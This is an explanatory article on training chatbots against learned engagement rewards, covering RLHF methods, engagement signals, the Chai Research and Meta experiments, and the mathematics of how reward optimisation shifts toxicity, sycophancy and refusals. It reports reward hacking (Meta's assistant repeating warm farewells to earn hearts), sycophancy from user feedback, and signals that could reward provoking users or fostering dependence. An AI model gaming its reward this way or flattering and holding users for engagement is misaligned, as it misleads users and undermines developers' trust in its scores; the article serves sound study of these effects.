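# Side effects of optimising a chatbot for engagement: changes in toxicity, demographic bias and safety behaviour

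## How a chatbot is trained against a learned reward

Developers train a chatbot built on a large language model in several rounds. In the first, the model learns language from a huge body of text. In later rounds, developers train it to give answers that people prefer, often using a learned reward, which is a second model that reads a conversation and scores the quality of the latest response. The score usually estimates how paid annotators would judge the response. A company that runs a chat service can instead train the second model on its users' behaviour, such as whether they reply or leave a heart, so that the score estimates engagement. Training the chatbot to raise that score can have unintended effects, including changes in how often it is rude, how it treats demographic groups and whether it refuses harmful requests.

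The general procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a three-step version that later researchers have widely copied. They used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

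Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model can also produce the insults and stereotypes found in its training text. Later training mostly changes how likely each kind of response is.

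For convenience, researchers treat the chatbot as a probability distribution over responses. They call the model in training the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate chosen examples. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example response, −log π(y | x), averaged over the data, so training makes the examples more likely. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. The choice of examples shapes the chatbot's character even before the reward-based stage. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a model fine-tuned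 on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its responses bland. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured toxicity, bias and other traits before SFT, after SFT and after the reward-based stage, and found that SFT alone changed some of these traits.

### Two ways to fit a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), instead of probabilities for the next token. The choice of loss function depends on the training data.

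Annotators normally compare responses. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that the preferred answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻ to

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero between the scores means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

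L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ].

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The resulting measure of preference is fairly rough. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some annotators predicted the choices of others about 70% of the time. The reward model that Li and colleagues used ranked 69% of unseen pairs correctly.

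Users of a live chatbot seldom compare anything. They see one response and react to it or do not, which leaves the developer with a label s of 1 or 0 for each response and no rejected twin. Binary cross-entropy suits such data. The reward model outputs a probability p(x, y) that the user will give the signal, and the loss is

L = −E[ s log p(x, y) + (1 − s) log(1 − p(x, y)) ].

Irvine and colleagues define their reward as the probability that a response was engaging given the conversation so far, with labels such as whether the user wrote back. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a user of Meta's assistant will attach a heart emoji to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team repeated the positive examples until they made up 10% of a million training examples. The reward model's output therefore no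 longer matches the real chance of a heart, though it can still rank responses correctly.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for that prompt changes nothing, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. With yes/no labels, the score also depends on the prompt. Hearts at Meta are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, so a response can score well partly because of the conversation it appears in. Han and colleagues used both kinds of reward model in one system, combining their heart predictor with a helpfulness model, fitted to annotators' pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a separate safety model.

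### The objective and the penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy that scores highly without straying too far from where it began. The usual objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price. Suppose a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start: the logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that response must earn 0.23 more in reward to pay for the change.

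Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text it saw in its own training, and a policy free to go anywhere may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a known result about the best possible policy under this objective:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. A small β makes the factor steep.

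### One update of PPO

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model because there are too many possible responses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches it in small steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard choice for RLHF.

Each update begins with the current policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from this score, token by token. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the episode ends after a single response, so the reward covers that response but nothing later in the conversation.

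Next the program calculates an advantage, A, for every token. Another model, the value function, has predicted at each point in the response how much reward was still to come. The advantage is the reward that followed minus that prediction. If the value function predicted 0.4 and the response went on to receive 0.7, the advantage at that point is +0.3, and training should make the token more likely. If the advantage is negative, training should make the token less likely.

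The last part limits how far one batch can push. Let ρ be the token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the program drew the sample. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. A token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 can gain from the update until it reaches 0.12. Past that point the expression is flat and the token contributes no further push. For a negative advantage the floor is 0.08. If the token's probability has drifted the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the update still pulls it back. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice before the policy writes fresh samples.

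The clip makes training much more stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. But the clip restrains only how far the policy moves from the previous batch's policy. Thousands of small clipped steps in one direction can still take a chatbot a long way from its starting point, so the procedure also includes a KL penalty, which penalises the total distance.

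### Best-of-N, rejection fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

PPO with a value function uses four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy, the reward model and the value function. Many of the experiments on engagement used a method that needs fewer computing resources.

Best-of-N does not change the chatbot's weights. The system draws N responses, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues chose it to test their reward model quickly before any attempt at PPO, and some of their tests used N = 4. A response can be selected only if it is drawn, so best-of-four makes any given response at most four times as likely. PPO has no such limit, and Lambert notes that it typically produces a much larger KL divergence. A trait that barely changes under best-of-four may therefore change considerably under PPO with the same reward model.

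Rejection fine-tuning, which many papers call rejection sampling, then trains the model on the highest-scoring responses, with the same loss as SFT. The selection rule affects which prompts appear in the training set. Lambert's worked example has five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives every prompt one place in the training set, while keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall gives one prompt two places and another none. With an engagement reward fitted to yes/no labels, the overall rule would tilt the training data toward the kinds of conversation that draw reactions regardless of the response.

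Han and colleagues used a repeated form of this. At each of about 10,000 steps, the policy wrote four candidate responses and the highest-scoring one became the training example. A KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. They reasonably call the method reinforcement learning, but it is not PPO.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward, which gives β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

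L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Standard DPO needs pairs, so a developer who has only yes/no signals must first build them, for example by matching a response that got a heart with one that did not.

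### What developers use in 2026

PPO was the default when ChatGPT appeared, but it no longer is. The current text of Lambert's book describes a move to simpler related algorithms, especially group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used for its V3 and R1 models. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

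Developers now also train on rewards that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and many omit the KL penalty when they do. Omitting this penalty would be riskier with a reward for engagement, which a model has to estimate because no program can check it. In Lambert's judgement, rejection fine-tuning remains among the most widely used and least documented methods. The expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on techniques similar to best-of-N.

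### Proxy rewards and side effects

All of these methods maximise a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality that is wanted. At Meta, the wanted quality was user satisfaction, and the proxy was the predicted probability that a user would leave a heart. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they do not optimise satisfaction itself. When they optimised the score too hard, the chatbot began to close its messages repeatedly with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so farewells probably predicted hearts in the training data, and the chatbot could raise its score by saying goodbye.

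This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score through a feature that the reward model overvalues, without improving the quality the score was meant to track. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In reward hacking, the policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

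A side effect is a change in a behaviour that the reward was not meant to target. The farewells are one example, since Meta did not intend to teach the assistant to say goodbye. Side effects can also occur without the model exploiting the reward. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, and training on such scores can make the policy refuse less.

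Rewards based on annotators' judgments also have side effects. After training with PPO, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in. *KARMA* (2026), which tests a reward model built on Reddit conversations, raises the possibility that training for engagement will reinforce toxic language if toxic comments are the ones that draw engagement.

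## Engagement signals and what they stand in for

Engagement is how much and how persistently people use a chatbot, including how many messages they send, how long they stay and whether they return. A service can measure all of this from its logs. Developers usually hope that engagement indicates satisfaction, approval or benefit, which are harder to measure. Satisfaction is a user's sense that a conversation gave them what they wanted. Approval is a favourable judgement of a particular response, such as a thumbs-up. Benefit means that the person is better off for having used the chatbot, perhaps in ways that become clear only months later.

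Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk to it for longer and be more likely to return. This is often reasonable for an entertainment app, but it can fail badly elsewhere. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how to cancel a subscription. The chatbot gives a wrong answer and defends it, and the customer sends six more increasingly angry messages before giving up. Another customer asks the same question, gets the right answer and closes the window. If a response counts as engaging whenever the user writes back, the angry conversation supplies six positive examples, including the original wrong answer, and one negative. The correct answer counts as a negative example because the second customer did not reply. A reward model fitted to many such cases would learn to score the wrong answer above the right one.

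Developers know that engagement can overstate or understate how well a chatbot has served its user. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues treat a long user reply as a good sign but concede that it could be a tirade against the chatbot. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

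Users can also approve of responses that don't benefit them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, which probably contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its chatbot should behave, makes a similar distinction between what users want and what benefits them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it. They warn that applications optimised for engagement can fail their users' long-term interests.

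### Turning signals into labels

To train on a signal, a developer has to decide which responses count as 1 and which as 0. Developers can define the same signal differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where a conversation counts as continuing only if the user writes again within ten minutes. The table lists common definitions and, in its last column, unwanted behaviour that could earn the same label. Researchers have observed some of these behaviours, such as the premature farewells at Meta, while others are only inferred from how the label works.

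| Signal | How it becomes a label | Unwanted behaviour that could also earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply or no reply | 1 if the user writes again, 0 if not | Provoking the user, or leaving the answer incomplete |
| Length of the next message | 1 if it has at least a set number of words; Pang and colleagues tried 5 and 20 | Making mistakes that take a long message to correct |
| Sentiment of the next message | 1 if a classifier finds it positive or joyful | Flattering the user or agreeing with a false belief |
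| Conversation length | 1 for every response except the last few | Stalling, or discouraging the user from leaving |
| Regeneration request | 0 if the user asks for another version, 1 otherwise | Complying with a harmful request, if users tend to retry refusals |
| Star rating | 1 if the rating reaches a threshold, counting only rated responses | Telling users what they want to hear, or asking for a high rating |
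| Thumbs up or down | 1 if the user gives that thumb, 0 otherwise, often with a separate model for each | Endorsing a bad plan |
| Emoji reaction | 1 if the user adds a heart, 0 otherwise | Closing the conversation early with a warm goodbye |
| Upvotes | The vote total, or a preference for the higher-voted of two comments | Mocking outsiders, or repeating what the forum's majority believes |
| Retention | 1 if the user is active again after a set number of days | Encouraging emotional dependence |

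Upvotes differ from the other signals because they normally come from people outside the exchange. A Reddit comment can get hundreds of upvotes even if the person it answers hated it.

Most users react to very few messages, so when hearts are the signal, a 0 can mean that the user disliked the response or that they liked it and did not bother to react. Star ratings avoid this problem because unrated responses are left out, but the ratings can be lopsided. Chai Research requests ratings for 5% of responses. Of the ratings it receives, 84% are four stars, the maximum, and 1.6% are one star.

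Retention is closer to what companies want, but it is difficult to train on. A user who comes back after a month may have seen hundreds of responses, and the log doesn't show which of them mattered. Han and colleagues warn that signals that are very long-term or unrelated to particular responses can be much harder to model. Even within a single conversation, Pang and colleagues could not train an effective model to predict either how many more messages or how many more words a user would write.

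Developers tend to train on an immediate signal and check that it correlates with retention. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations do not establish that training a chatbot to get more hearts will keep more users, because people who give hearts on their first day may be people who would have stayed anyway.

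### Dialogue systems before large language models

Researchers were training chatbots on implicit signals before InstructGPT. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argued that asking people to press a button after good responses does not scale, and that a chatbot should learn from the way people respond. Over several months they collected conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, then wrote reward functions for the recorded conversations. Some rewarded positive sentiment in the user's messages, or a change from negative to positive. Others rewarded longer conversations and more words typed, which the team took as signs of engagement.

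The chatbot was trained with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that will follow each possible next word, rather than with PPO, which needs fresh responses from the current policy. The estimate extended past the end of the chatbot's message to the user's reply and later turns, so a response could earn credit for what happened later in the conversation. This was not possible in InstructGPT's training.

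Learning from a fixed set of recorded conversations let the team test a model before releasing it, but made training less reliable. Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of responses that are rare in the data, and without new conversations it cannot correct these estimates. Jaques and colleagues added a KL penalty for diverging from a pretrained language model and used the lowest of several noisy estimates of future reward. In live conversations, their method performed better than earlier algorithms for learning from fixed data.

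Some earlier systems also used implicit signals. Jaques and colleagues mention task-oriented systems that learned from users interrupting or starting over, and a chatbot trained with a model that estimated user sentiment. Early attempts to apply deep reinforcement learning to open conversation mostly used rewards that researchers wrote by hand, such as a reward for messages that were easy to answer.

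### The Chai Research experiments

The 2023 study by Irvine and colleagues applied the idea to a commercial service with millions of users. Its training set, which the company made public, contains 50 million partial conversations. Each ends with a chatbot response and is labelled with how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a new version and, where available, the star rating.

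The team calls its training targets pseudo-labels, because they come from users' behaviour and no annotator assigns them. For a conversation with N chatbot responses, the label for conversation length is

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K,

where i is the position of the response and K is the number of final responses that take the blame for the user's departure. With K = 1, a response is engaging if the user replied to it at all. With K = 2, a conversation of ten responses gives eight positive examples and two negative ones. The second kind of label is 0 if the user regenerated the response and 1 otherwise. The third is 1 if a rated response received at least a chosen number of stars.

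A full conversation appears in the data once for every chatbot response, so long conversations count for much more than short ones. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the platform had ten or fewer messages, while 1.2% had more than 500. Each of those long conversations supplies hundreds of examples, nearly all positive under the length label. The reward model therefore learns disproportionately from the tastes of the heaviest users.

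The reward models were versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used best-of-N, normally with N = 4, to select responses from a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers tested each reward model in live A/B experiments, assigning users at random to the plain chatbot or to one with a reward model. The standard test tracked users for at least twelve hours and compared mean conversation length. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only about 5. Drawing 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but it also raised the cost and the waiting time. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

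To measure retention, the team gave separate groups of at least 10,000 new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or none, and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration requests | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
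| The user does not regenerate the response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The first model lengthened conversations most but had the smallest effect on retention. In a blog post, Chai Research calls retention its main measure of success and conversation length a cheaper approximation to it. Choosing a reward model by conversation length would have led to the wrong choice in this experiment. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the second and third models are hard to separate, but both appear to have done better than the first. Continuation and retention both measure engagement, but optimising for continuation was a poor way to raise retention.

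Among the reward models based on star ratings, one that predicted a rating of at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, and one that predicted at least two stars did almost as well. Predicting the full four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. The team concluded that avoiding bad responses mattered more than seeking the best ones. Another possible explanation is that people give four stars out of habit, in which case the top rating carries little information.

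The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length and more than 30% in retention, but the largest length gain in the detailed results is 54%. That gain came from adding a reward model to a differently fine-tuned GPT-J chatbot that had already lengthened conversations by 16% on its own. The 30% gain in retention came from the reward model that lengthened conversations by 17%. The paper also has unfinished passages, such as one that gives the improvement from using K = 2 as "X%".

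A few very long conversations can also swing the mean conversation length, because lengths on Chai's platform follow a power law with a slope of about −1.8, and a distribution of that shape has no finite mean. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of at most 100 messages. This makes the measure more stable but leaves out the most intensive use of the app. If a reward model stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 110, the average no longer includes it.

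Random assignment makes the study good evidence that choosing responses by predicted engagement increases engagement. Irvine and colleagues did not measure toxicity or demographic bias, so their results do not show whether the selected responses were ruder, more sexual or more prejudiced than the discarded ones. They also proposed PPO but did not train the chatbot on the reward. In its post, Chai Research promises reinforcement learning for a later instalment.

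### What companies disclose about their products

Meta has published the most detailed accounts of recent practice. Its researchers tested the heart-trained versions of the Meta AI assistant on live users. Nie and colleagues gave user signals a smaller role in their work on the company's AI characters. They fitted models to five signals: continuing within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-up, which helped select responses for rejection fine-tuning. The data remained noisy even after extensive filtering, and the team calls the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

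The main reward for the characters came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. The developers also set out to raise engagement among real users, and tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of the eight versions they deployed beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement and 19.4% in its depth. Keeping the versions that users engage with most is itself a form of optimisation, and it can make a chatbot drift towards whatever holds attention even when the reward includes no engagement signal.

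OpenAI has confirmed that it trained ChatGPT on user reactions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a statement reposted on the company's forum, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how its models learn to behave. OpenAI later said that the April 2025 update had added a reward signal based on this feedback. The company also tests candidate models on small groups of users, looking at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI reported that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how.

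User signals also train ChatGPT's router, which chooses the model that answers. GPT-5, as launched in 2025, was a set of models with such a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router on measured correctness, users' preferences between responses, and when users switched models. An engagement signal used this way can change which of the models a person talks to without changing those models' weights.

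OpenAI's stated goals have become more specific about time. In August 2025 the company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, although it did look at whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October, its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of intended model behaviour, barred the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling as a goal of its own. The rule's examples did not include time spent. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, describes the rule as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

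OpenAI decides which time counts as "non-beneficial". The *Model Spec* describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but OpenAI deliberately leaves out training details, so readers cannot tell from it which signals enter the reward. Outside reporting suggests that engagement still matters commercially. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to raise it without making the chatbot sycophantic again.

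Anthropic has a similar aim for Claude. Askell and Carlsmith want it to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and to avoid encouraging excessive use or reliance that is not in the person's interest. The document that states this aim is used directly in training, so the aim is more than a public promise, but we cannot tell from it whether users' ratings or return visits also influence the model.

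Less is known about companion apps, where engagement is closest to being the product. Nie and colleagues list Chai, Character.ai, Talkie.ai and Replika as services with millions of users, and describe the development of conversational models as largely opaque.

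## Why raising one score changes other behaviour

Training against a reward model raises or lowers the probability of whole responses. When a response scores well, training makes everything in it more likely, including its length, its tone and any insult it contains. If a chatbot's hostile replies score slightly higher than its friendly ones, training will make it more hostile, even if the reward's definition doesn't include hostility.

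### How a small gap in scores becomes a large shift

The best policy under a KL penalty gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Let g(y) measure some trait of response y, such as 1 for a hostile reply and 0 for any other. Let η = 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty. For a given prompt x, the trait's average under the best policy is

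E_η[g] = Σ π₀(y | x) g(y) exp(η r(x, y)) / Σ π₀(y | x) exp(η r(x, y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses. Differentiating with respect to η gives

dE_η[g] / dη = E_η[g r] − E_η[g] · E_η[r] = Cov_η(g, r).

The right-hand side is the covariance of the trait with the reward, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher. As the penalty weakens, the trait's average changes at a rate equal to this covariance, whatever the reason for it. Hostile replies might score well because the reward model has learned that hostility keeps people typing, or because this chatbot's hostile replies happen to be its funniest.

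For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average score, where p is the trait's current share of responses. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's replies are hostile and that these score 0.1 higher than the rest, with no variation within each group. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that a hostile reply would win 52.5% of comparisons with a friendly one, which is barely better than a coin toss. The odds of a hostile reply are multiplied by exp(0.1/β):

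| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 23.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 45.1% |

The covariance at the start is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, so each unit of 1/β initially adds 0.9 percentage points. At β = 0.1, a linear estimate would be 19%. The true figure is higher because p(1 − p) grows as the share approaches one half. A team that tested only β = 0.5 could easily miss the rise of two points in a small test.

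In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this relation to explain why chatbots come to agree with users' false beliefs. They also show that, at any β, a trait's share changes by exactly p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all responses.

When scores vary within each group, a few very high ones can dominate these averages. Suppose that every friendly reply scores 0, while 19 in 20 hostile replies score −0.1 and the twentieth scores 0.5. Hostile replies score lower on average than friendly ones, and under a strong penalty (β = 0.5) their share falls from 10% to 9.2%. Under a weaker penalty (β = 0.1) it rises to 46%. A side effect measured under a strong penalty can therefore go in the opposite direction under a weaker one.

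Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in average score predicts the direction of change. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-N to a chatbot trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Drawing more candidates made the chatbot more sycophantic on prompts where endorsement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A PPO-trained version was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, but they compared those two only across all prompts together.

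### When the side effect is an improvement

A negative covariance has the opposite effect. If hostile replies scored 0.1 lower instead of 0.1 higher, their share at β = 0.1 would fall from 10% to 3.9%. An engagement reward can make a chatbot politer if rudeness drives users away. It may do this on some topics while making the chatbot ruder on others, in which case an average over all topics could show no change.

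Refusing less often can be good or bad, depending on the request. Lambert recalls chatbots from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, apparently because of the word "kill". A reward that discouraged refusals would have improved those answers, but it could also lead a chatbot to help with a real request for violence. A developer has to count refusals of harmless and harmful requests separately to tell whether fewer refusals are an improvement.

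### What has to be true for hostility to rise

For training on an engagement signal to make a chatbot more hostile to its users, five things have to be true:

1. Hostile replies draw more engagement than other replies to the same prompt.
2. The reward model learns to score them higher.
3. The chatbot is sometimes hostile on the training prompts, so that training has something to reinforce.
4. The KL penalty leaves room for the change.
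5. The change carries over to the prompts that users write.

Each of these is open to doubt. Hostility and engagement can be correlated in a service's logs without hostile replies drawing more engagement. For example, political arguments may contain more insults and more messages than recipe requests, even if an insulting reply to any given prompt draws no more engagement than a polite one. The covariance in the formula compares responses to the same prompt, so differences between topics do not affect it.

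Users' reactions may, however, be more biased towards agreement than annotators' judgements. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because people tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. Replies, hearts and thumbs all come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Even if hostile replies draw more engagement, the reward model may fail to learn this if the data are too sparse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The reward model may also score hostile replies lower even if they win most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the gap in average score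 depends on the average log-odds of winning, which gives heavy weight to lopsided losses. Suppose a hostile reply wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of its pairings with friendly ones and 1% of the time in the rest. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so hostile replies get lower scores on average.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built chatbots whose better answers also carried an irrelevant trait, then had a language model rank the answers by quality. The reward model fitted to these rankings scored answers with the trait higher, even when two answers had otherwise similar content, and optimising for its scores made the trait much more common. In a control where answers with and without the trait were about equally good, the trait did not spread. The team created the link between trait and quality on purpose, so the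 experiment does not show how often such links arise in ordinary training.

The same experiments showed that a trait can become more common even if the reward model has not learned to favour it. Several independent reward models scored responses with the trait lower than matched responses without it, yet selecting responses with these models still made the trait more common, because better answers tended to have it. A counterfactual test, which changes only the trait and compares the scores, would have revealed no problem with these reward models.

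The size of the change depends on the chatbot's starting behaviour because of the factor p(1 − p). With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, a hostile share of 10% becomes 23.2%, a share of 1% becomes 2.7%, and a share of zero stays at zero. A chatbot that is polite in ordinary conversation may still be hostile when playing a villain or answering an insult, so ordinary politeness does not rule out this side effect.

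Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that the starting policy alone can decide the outcome. They construct four starting policies that, with the same reward model, correction to it and test data, produce results ranging from clean success to harmful failure. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reward model that was harmless for one chatbot will be so for another.

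The KL penalty is a weak safeguard because it limits the total change in the distribution of responses and does not protect any particular trait. In the worked example, raising hostility from 10% to 45.1% produces a KL divergence of only 0.41. By comparison, best-of-four sampling, a mild form of optimisation, gives 0.64 under the usual best-of-N formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. A stronger penalty would reduce both the side effect and the intended gain. If the reward replaces the trait in the derivation, the average reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. For small changes, each extra point of average reward therefore changes the trait's average by Cov(g, r)/Var(r), whatever the value of β.

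The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real chatbot uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. Whether it does has to be tested, and the effect can be uneven. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot on general instructions with a penalty on length, and it became much less accurate on trivia questions but no less accurate on a multiple-choice test. Hahm and colleagues found that the trait they studied also spread with three other collections of prompts. But they built new preference data and a new reward model from each collection, so their result shows that the process repeats, not how far a habit learned on one set of prompts carries over to another.

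Developers can check much of this before training. They can sample many responses to each prompt from the current chatbot, score each one for reward and toxicity, and calculate the covariance between the two scores within each prompt. This takes far less compute than a PPO run. The covariance predicts the direction of small changes well, but it is less reliable for large ones, where rare high-reward responses can dominate.

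### How far best-of-N results carry over to PPO

Much of the evidence on engagement rewards comes from best-of-N, so it matters whether the same side effects would appear under PPO. Shapira and colleagues also derive an exact formula for best-of-N. The average of a trait g changes by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Best-of-N therefore depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, while the KL-penalised optimum also depends on how far apart their scores are. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N unchanged but has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as halving β.

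In the worked example, where hostile replies always score 0.1 higher, best-of-four picks a hostile reply whenever at least one of the four candidates is hostile. This happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4% of the time, and would even if the gap were 0.001. If the scores within each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap of 0.1 rarely decides the winner, and best-of-four raises hostility only to about 10.9%. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum still gives the same shares as before, including 23.2% at β = 0.1. Best-of-four can therefore produce a larger or smaller side effect than PPO, depending on how much scores vary for other reasons.

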